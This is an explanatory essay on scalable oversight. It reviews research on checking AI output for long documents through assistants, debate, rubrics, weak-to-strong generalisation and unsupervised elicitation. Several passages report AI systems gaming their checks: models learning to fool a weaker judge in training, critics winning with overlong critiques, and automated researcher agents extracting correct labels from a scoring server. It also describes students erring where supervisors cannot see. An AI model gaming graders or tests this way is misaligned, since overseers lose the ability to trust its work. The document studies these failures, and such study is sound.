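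The two claims can still appear together in a higher-level summary, but only if the summaries below it keep both. Wu and colleagues generally aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten at each step. If a summary keeps one claim in eight, regardless of subject, the chance that both claims remain is 1 in 64 after one round and 1 in 4,096 after two. A good summary would keep a delivery date more often than a minor detail, so the chance is higher for important contradictions.

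The developer could instead have annotators read every pair of parts together. A document of 100,000 words split into 20 equal parts has 190 pairs of 10,000 words each. Reading them all would take about 127 hours at 250 words a minute, compared with 6.7 hours to read the document once. Annotators could still miss a contradiction that involves three clauses, because each clause could be in a different part.

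### Checking what a model proposes

A model can also search the whole document and show a person what it finds. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built CLAIRE, described in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, to search Wikipedia for passages that contradict a given statement. They built it because people seemed good at judging whether two passages conflict but slow at finding the right pages. In one case, a table dated a French noble title 23 years too early, while other evidence on Wikipedia gave the correct year, 1515. CLAIRE shows the editor the conflicting passages, explains unfamiliar terms and distinguishes people with similar names. The editor decides whether the contradiction is real.

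Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent half an hour looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on a different article without it, using any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. With CLAIRE, they found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour. The gain is large, but the group was small, and the researchers had chosen articles that they knew contained several inconsistencies. The figure also doesn't measure recall, the share of an article's inconsistencies that the editors found, because an editor who finds five instead of three has improved by about two-thirds whether the article contains six or sixty.

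Editors still need to check CLAIRE's judgments. When Semnani and colleagues ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts, it flagged 44, and people confirmed only 23 of these as inconsistent. On a separate set of facts that people had labelled, CLAIRE gave an inconsistent fact a higher suspicion score than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured both the precision and the recall of a tool that uses GPT-5 to list objective mistakes in AI research papers, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. GPT-5 then checks the list for false alarms. The researchers reviewed 316 reported mistakes in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that they had helped write. The tool found 60% of these errors,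 with the highest rate for mathematical errors (67%) and the lowest for wrong cross-references (54%).

Perfect checking of the tool's proposals would raise precision from 83% to 100% but leave recall unchanged, because checking does not find mistakes that the tool never proposed. If the tool also finds 60% of natural mistakes, the 263 confirmed ones are part of about 438, and about 175 are still in the papers. A model trained on the checked lists would learn to miss the kinds of mistakes that the tool misses.

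The 83% may be somewhat too high, because the people who checked the tool's reports had built it. They also chose only papers in which the tool had reported at least one potentially serious mistake.

To raise recall, someone has to look for errors that the tool didn't list. Suppose a reader finds 29% of the errors unaided, as the BMJ's reviewers did with one paper's major errors, and the tool finds 60%. If they miss errors independently, together they find 1 − (0.71 × 0.40), or about 72%. The reader should probably search before seeing the tool's list, because a convincing list makes it tempting to stop looking.

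### Model-written critiques

OpenAI saw something like this when it gave annotators draft critiques of ChatGPT's code to edit. The annotators often deleted comments from the drafts but less often added their own. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to write these drafts. For most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into a piece of code, described it, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. Critic models trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

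On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They still made fewer comments than the model, and sometimes did not know the library involved.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second annotators rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two rates are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. But flagging suspicious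 answers is useful, since there are too many answers to review them all again.

People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They helped by removing some of its invented bugs and trivial complaints. The code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many lines, which are more like contradictions between distant pages.

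### When people trust the assistant too much

An assistant can help a person with a task and still do better working alone. *Sandwiching*, a research design that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests for this. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results only at the end. The participants are in the same position as experts facing a task beyond their own ability, except that someone can check afterwards whether they succeeded.

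Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version, using known answers instead of experts. Participants chatted with a model about specialised exam questions, or about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to read. The table shows average accuracy.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
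| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either people alone or the model alone. But participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Nobody could give them that feedback on a task beyond expert ability. Bowman and colleagues also left out one unusually strong participant from each group of five. Even when the remaining participants were collectively most confident (99%), their answers were right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the story.

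*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reanalyses these data and suggests a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and copies a model that is right on 65% of the others scores 75.5% without evaluating any arguments. This strategy can't improve on the model's own answers when people know nothing that the model doesn't.

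Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions that few of them could answer, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, and the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always copying its direct answer. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Reading arguments for both answers first made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

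Other research has found the same problem. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both only where people were better than the AI on their own.

A developer can give people only the cases they are likely to judge better than a model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this idea on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. A fact-checking model judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3%. Using the people's votes for those 280 and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

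Jain and colleagues then varied what people saw when they judged the difficult sentences. Showing only the model's search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy did not fall (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the model was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they did without help. When people saw only the evidence and their judgments were combined by majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

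For a long contract, this suggests showing the annotator pages 12 and 480 side by side, without the model's opinion that they conflict. But this may stop helping as annotators gain practice. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practised people, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them do worse. Sorting by confidence also can't catch a contradiction that the model never detects, because the model then has no doubtful case to pass on.

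### Debate between models

A person who hears only one adviser may not know what to question. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The developer can use the verdict as a label or a reward. Debate should favour true answers if defending a false claim is harder than exposing it.

In an early test of debate, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that people answered about equally well with or without the arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had more success with human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. The judges could not read the story they were asked about, but the debaters could, and showed them short quotations from it. Judges were right 84%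 of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, there was no difference between the two methods.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got good results with models, using similar questions about stories that the judges could not read:

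| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also selected arguments for persuasiveness. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. The debate result is encouraging because rewarding a model for a judge's approval tends to make it more persuasive, as happened with the trained models that misled human graders.

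In both of these studies, part of the benefit may have come from seeing the right quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic. Debate again beat an adviser with a randomly assigned side. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An annotator with a thousand-page contract is between a judge who can't see the text and one who can see all of it, because the annotator can open any page but can't read them all. The experiments with hidden stories may therefore be the better guide to long documents.

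Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what makes debate work when no information is hidden from the judge. One model solved programming or logic problems, a second copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat these two conditions as a hypothesis.

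The newest experiment with human judges shows a smaller benefit from debate than Khan and colleagues found. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Weighting several judges' votes by their confidence raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

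So debate corrects some false beliefs. But a label that is wrong 42% of the time is not much use on its own, since guessing between the two possible answers would have been wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues' judges probably did better partly because they had passed a selection test and could rely on quotations that a program had checked against the story.

Among weaker model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

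Google DeepMind has also used debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model solved mathematics problems and a weaker model judged its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, earning a reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

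Accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important than the two extra points. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so can't stop training in time. But the critic could also fool the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. A critique of that length can cite two conflicting clauses but leaves little room to explain how a 300-page report is slanted.

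Debate could make it easier to judge whether a list of problems is complete. If one model says that a contract contains no further contradictions, its opponent can win by naming one, and the annotator only has to check the two pages involved. But this works only if the opponent finds the contradiction. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the mistakes judges made after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Two copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same things, including the kinds of omission that no system noticed when reviewing psychology papers.

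### Grading by rubric

With a rubric, experts write the criteria for judging answers in advance. A model then checks each answer against the criteria, and the share of criteria the answer meets becomes its grade or its reward in reinforcement learning.

In the work on altered court opinions and company filings, training with such a reward worked slightly better than fine-tuning alone. But a model wrote the reward's criteria, so the result doesn't show how well expert rubrics would work.

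Even when experts write the criteria, a model may meet them without doing the task well. Suppose a rubric for reviewing contracts requires a list of contradictions, a page reference for each, an explanation of why the passages conflict and a ranking by seriousness. A review can meet all four criteria by reporting three trivial date errors, even if it misses the conflicting delivery periods. Similarly, if a medical rubric gives a point for mentioning emergency care, a model can earn it by adding the same warning to every answer, including one about a mild rash.

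More specific criteria prevent this, but somebody has to find the problems first. Suppose a contract has ten contradictions and the experts' rubric lists the six they found. A review that reports only those six gets 6 out of 6, and so does a review that reports all ten. If the rubric also deducts half a point for each unlisted entry, to discourage false alarms, the complete review gets only 4. Reinforcement learning would then teach the model to leave out contradictions the experts missed. The developer can avoid this by having a person check unlisted entries and add the real ones to the rubric, but then the human work can't all be done in advance.

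How a developer combines the criteria into a reward also matters. If a model meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, and its failures are unrelated, its average score is 90%, but only 35% of its answers meet all ten (0.9¹⁰). An answer with nine correct points and a dangerous dose would also score 90%. Rewarding only answers that meet every criterion avoids this, but a weaker model that meets each criterion 60% of the time would be rewarded about once in 165 attempts and learn very slowly. A compromise is to give no reward if the answer fails a criterion experts marked as essential.

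For subtle bias, one advantage of a rubric is that it shows whose judgement the model is learning. A rubric for reports on a factory closure might have one criterion for giving the company's reasons and another for describing what happened to the workers. Anyone can read these criteria and object to them, which is much harder to do with a thousand separate verdicts from annotators. Another developer might add a criterion for covering the effect on the town's other businesses, and a model trained on that rubric would learn a different idea of a fair report.

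## Can a strong model learn from weaker supervisors or easier tasks?

Assistants, debates and rubrics are ways to get better labels. A developer could instead train on labels that are poor or cover only easy cases, and hope the model does better than its training data. This could work because imperfect labels may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has.

### A small model supervises a large one

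Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. For each task they trained three models:

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. It then labelled new examples and made some mistakes.
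2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

If the student does better than its supervisor, weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

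If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as good as its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A high PGR can reflect a small improvement. If the ceiling were 62%, a student at 61% would also score 0.5, and that one-point gain could easily be due to chance.

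The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred (reward modelling).

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
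| --- | --- | --- |
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 when the models were closer in size | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations |

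The confidence reward had the largest effect. Suppose the weak label for two clauses is "no contradiction", but the student gives "contradiction" a probability of 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers that probability, while the reward raises it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the reward increased the median PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller students, whose confidence was probably less justified.

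Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the most relevant to long reviews, because developers use reward models in training for open-ended answers. Weak labels also worked worst on this task. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.1 means the student scores 62%.

Burns and colleagues list several ways a small model is a poor substitute for a human supervisor. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than these students copied a small model's. People may also make different kinds of mistakes than small models do. The pretraining data already contained human text about many of the tasks, such as simple science questions, which may have made the students' abilities easier to bring out than abilities no person has ever demonstrated in writing.

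They partly addressed this last concern with image models. A student model pretrained only on unlabelled images did much better than the older model that supervised it.

### When a student can do better than its labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation should work when the student already has the ability and the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate. Correct answers can outweigh scattered errors, but the student can easily learn an error that follows a simple rule.

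Human misses in long documents may well follow such a rule. Suppose lawyers find most contradictions between neighbouring pages but hardly any between pages more than 100 apart. A strong model could learn to report only the nearby ones. It would then agree with the lawyers almost perfectly, even if it could have recognised the distant contradictions.

Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited training data, a student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly has a PGR of zero. To outperform its supervisor, the student must therefore not fit the labels too closely. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on language questions and 0.05 on reward modelling. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which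 developers don't have for tasks beyond expert ability.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but the result may be specific to small models' errors, which large models have had little practice predicting.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined what pretraining contributes. In their mathematical model, learning a task means finding the right direction in a space with a huge number of dimensions. A model that starts from a random direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, and on hard tasks it makes no real progress even with correct labels. Pretraining can start it close enough for weak labels to pull it closer. After long training, the upper bound on its squared distance from the correct direction approaches

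7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here δ is the step size of each update, G reflects the noise in individual updates, μ is how strongly correct labels pull the model towards the right direction, and φ is the supervisor's systematic bias. Smaller steps reduce 7δG/μ, but the other term shrinks only if the supervisor becomes less biased. Halving φ cuts that term to a quarter, while collecting more labels with the same bias leaves it unchanged.

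Yao and colleagues then tested two real models, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved throughout pretraining. Much smaller models supervised them in judging which answers were more helpful or harmless. Roughly the first 15 saved versions of Pythia failed to beat their supervisor. Later versions succeeded, and then the improvement levelled off, as the theory predicts. These tests covered only preferences between answers, so they don't show whether the same pattern holds for harder reasoning.

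Pretraining may not be necessary in every setting. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied simple two-layer networks in which the student is wider than its supervisor. Under certain assumptions, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. Other targets or stopping times give a smaller improvement or none. These networks are very different from language models, so the tests on Pythia and OLMo are probably the better guide for instruction fine-tuning.

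### Errors where the supervisor cannot see

A student model can outperform its supervisor on average and still make mistakes where the supervisor is least able to notice them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* by giving students two conflicting goals. A weak model's labels taught the student to prefer harmless answers. At the same time, the student either received a reward for some harmful predictions or learned from separate data to prefer helpful answers.

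The researchers compared each student with one trained only to prefer harmless answers, to find the cases that the second goal had turned from right to wrong. Their score was the fraction of these cases in which the strong model knew the answer and the weak one did not. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 75%.

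When the models judged pairs of answers as reward models, the scores were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest supervisor. Scores rose as the gap between the models grew. Using an intermediate model lowered them somewhat, and training only on labels the supervisor had got right with high confidence did not help.

Yang and colleagues call this deception, which seems too strong. Outside a weak supervisor's knowledge, its labels are often wrong or uncertain, so they do little to constrain the student's answers. A second goal would then change those answers most easily, even if the student had no representation of its supervisor's knowledge. The researchers argue against a purely mechanical explanation because the scores grew faster than the area covered only by the strong model's knowledge, but that comparison does not account for how weakly the labels constrain each answer.

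The practical danger is the same under either explanation. Suppose a developer trains a model to review contracts, using lawyers' labels and ratings from users who like short reports. To keep its reports short, the model has to leave something out, and training penalizes it least for omitting contradictions that the lawyers never marked. The lawyers who check its reports will not notice these omissions.

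A developer could try to train only on trustworthy labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to estimate which labels are trustworthy from the weak model's internal representations rather than from its text alone. It cites earlier work in which confidently wrong labels did severe damage when the new examples differed from the training examples. Long contracts would differ in this way from the shorter ones that annotators can label well.

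### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found methods that greatly improved PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

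They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared their findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, the copies reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, this improvement would raise the student from 64.6% to 79.4%.

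Many of the agents' methods treated the weak labels as clues rather than answers. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, worked roughly like this:

1. Ask the untrained student which answer it prefers, using several prompts and both orders of the two answers.
2. Use the strength and stability of these preferences to estimate where the weak supervisor is unreliable.
3. Combine the preferences with the weak labels to produce a new probability for each label.
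4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use the trained student to revise them, and repeat.

If the weak label favours answer A but the student consistently prefers B, the new label may favour B. This works only if the student's own preferences contain useful information. Another method rewarded the student for giving the same verdict regardless of the order of the two answers, and had a PGR of 0.93.

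Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on two tasks they had not used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 for judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 for judging code. Their second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

Anthropic then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise, so the success on small models hasn't yet carried over to a production model. Wen and colleagues think the model's initial preferences on these comparisons were too weak to correct the labels. They tested only one idea, and had the model choose between A and B without reasoning first, so a better version might work.

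Some of the agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the student to choose it, without using the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also recovered correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. The agents could still submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 partly results from fitting the test. The transfer to mathematics is better evidence that the best method was sound.

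The search relied on a score based on correct labels. A developer with a task beyond expert ability could apply a method the agents had already found, but could not run the same search on that task.

### Training on easy examples

A developer can also avoid wrong labels by training only on examples that people can label correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how well this prepares a model for harder ones. Their measure is similar to PGR, but its baseline is the strong model without any training examples:

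supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If these accuracies are 58%, 60% and 50%, training on easy examples recovers 80% of the gap between using no examples and using hard ones.

In most experiments the figure was between 70% and 100%. The main model, Llama-2-70b, answered college science questions about as well after seeing ten high-school examples as after seeing ten college ones. When the researchers assumed that hard questions were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones, easy data gave better results than hard data once 10% of the easy labels were wrong.

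The benefit declined as the difference in difficulty grew. For college science questions, 8th-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues think the examples brought out knowledge the models already had, and they don't claim to have taught them new skills. They also warn that the result may not extend to questions people can't answer reliably with any amount of effort, because their test required correct answers. Some of the test questions may have been in the models' pretraining data.

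*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used easy problems to train both a solver and a grader. The problems came from competition mathematics and had five levels of difficulty, with human supervision only for levels 1 to 3. The grader learned to judge each step of a solution. The solver then wrote many solutions to each new problem, and the final answer whose solutions had the highest total grader score was chosen. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a test covering all five levels.

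The researchers also used the grader as a reward for training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its score on the mixed test from 28.8% to 34.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from the easy problems:

| Training | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then rewards on easy problems only | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Then rewards on problems of all levels | 53.8% | 16.0% |

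The rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is about three more hard problems solved. The grader was more useful for choosing among finished solutions, and Sun and colleagues found that its advantage over a plain vote was larger on hard problems. In programming, a model trained on introductory tasks fully solved 6.0% of interview-level tasks with a single answer, and 10.7% when a grader trained on the same tasks picked the best of 16 answers.

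For contracts, the easy examples could be two-page agreements that a lawyer can check completely. A model might well learn from these how to judge whether two clauses conflict. But a short agreement with ten claims has only 45 pairs to compare, while the contracts discussed earlier have 1,999,000. If the model wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, it averages less than one false report per short agreement but makes about 20,000 in the long set. So even if its accuracy on each pair stays the same, a model that passes its tests on short agreements could be useless on the long ones.

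### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and used no outside labels at all. Their method searches for a set of labels that the model finds coherent, then fine-tunes the model on them. It gives each possible set a score:

U = α × P − I

To calculate P, the method hides each label in turn, measures the log-probability the model assigns to it given all the others, and adds up the results. I is the number of logical inconsistencies, and α sets the weight of P relative to I.

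Suppose the four claims are 17 × 6 = 102, 17 × 6 = 112, 23 + 58 = 81 and 23 + 58 = 71. Under a simple rule, two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. The labels true, false, true, false obey this rule and are easy to predict from one another, because they all reflect correct arithmetic. The labels true, false, false, true also obey it, but no obvious idea connects them, so P is lower. Without the rule, the search could label every claim true, which is very predictable.

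Trying every combination of labels would take far too long. The search instead starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any inconsistencies, and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as it goes on. It can also change earlier labels, which lets it correct a bad start.

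Llama 3 models fine-tuned on the resulting labels had the following accuracy:

| Task | Labels from the search | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Is an answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
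| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

The blog task comes closest to a task beyond the annotators' ability. People identified the bloggers' gender correctly only about 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have hidden most of what the model could do. Researchers could check the result without solving the task themselves because the bloggers had stated their gender.

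Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model with the method, then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, though it did worse on mathematics and code. The reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on the same number of human labels. So good human labels still helped, particularly on hard problems with definite answers.

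The researchers designed one task to make the method fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. Accuracy was no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems.

Subtle bias could cause a similar failure that is harder to notice. Suppose a developer wants to find reports that are unfair to factory workers, but the model's most familiar idea of bias is hostility between political parties. The search could find labels that are consistent and easy to predict but identify party bias instead of unfairness to workers.

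*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested for such problems in both unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods. All the methods did worse when the data had a prominent feature unrelated to truth. Some also did worse when one answer was much more common than the other, and they were often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several predictors helped only partly. All of these conditions are likely in document review, where contradictions are rare and fairness is partly a question of values. The paper warns that without correct labels, "failures could happen silently".

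Long documents add a practical difficulty because the original search needs all the labelled examples to fit into the model's input at once, which is impossible with hundreds of long contracts. Wen and colleagues avoided this for the assistant by fine-tuning a model on most of the labels and using it to revise the rest. They used this method on chat data with examples of up to thousands of tokens, far shorter than a set of contracts.

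### Tasks with no clear outcome to grade

Every result above comes from a task on which the researchers could look up the answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this is a serious limitation. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The paper is concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

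Their main example is using AI agents to research whether the next AI model is safe. Nobody can directly measure how a model will behave in every dangerous situation, so researchers have to judge its safety from indirect evidence. If agents learn from human approval, their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are least likely to catch.

A developer could instead train the agents on an easier task and hope that the ability carries over. For example, agents might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then have to design a new test that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the training will be no better than those tests. The developer also cannot measure whether the ability carried over, because that would require grading the new designs. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, which are to understand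 generalisation well enough to predict it or to find a better way to evaluate the real task.

Anthropic accepts part of this. It says it deliberately chose a research problem with a single objective score, and that most alignment problems are messier. It hopes that methods that work across many checkable tasks could later be used to train models for fuzzier ones.

The hope that skill on easier tasks will carry over to harder ones is more reasonable for some kinds of task than for others. A developer could measure what share of planted contradictions a model finds in documents of 20, 100 and 500 pages. If the share hardly changes, it would be fair to expect a similar result at 1,000 pages. Detecting bias has no similar scale of difficulty, because a model that is good at spotting loaded words may be no better than other models at noticing whose side of the story is missing.

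People also tend to discover mistakes in contracts eventually. If a model overlooks two conflicting delivery dates, the parties may notice the conflict when an order arrives late. This feedback is slow and expensive, but it can improve the next set of labels. Bowkis and colleagues worry about safety research because a mistake there could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

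### What a test on long documents would need

None of these experiments tested whether a model could find inconsistencies or bias in a long document. The closest task is probably a type of language question in the 2023 study, in which the model judges how one short statement bears on another. This resembles the last step of checking a contract, comparing two clauses after someone has found them. The other experiments used school questions, mathematics, code, chess moves and short pieces of text.

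Developers could run the missing experiment on contracts with planted contradictions. They would train a small model on correct labels for some of the contracts, have it label others, and train a large model on those labels. They would train another copy of the large model on the complete record of planted contradictions. If the small model found 30% of the contradictions in new contracts, the large model trained on its labels found 50%, and the fully supervised copy found 70%, weak supervision would have recovered half the gap in recall, a PGR of 0.5.

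They would also have to limit the number of reports, or a student that flagged every pair of clauses would have a PGR of (100 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 1.75. Replacing the small model's marks with lawyers' marks in some runs would help too, since the lawyers' misses are the ones that matter and may be easier for a large model to copy.

The experiment would not work for subtle bias, because the strong ceiling requires correct labels and people may not agree on which labels are correct. The same student could have a PGR of 0.8 when scored against labels from the minister's supporters and 0.2 when scored against labels from the critics.
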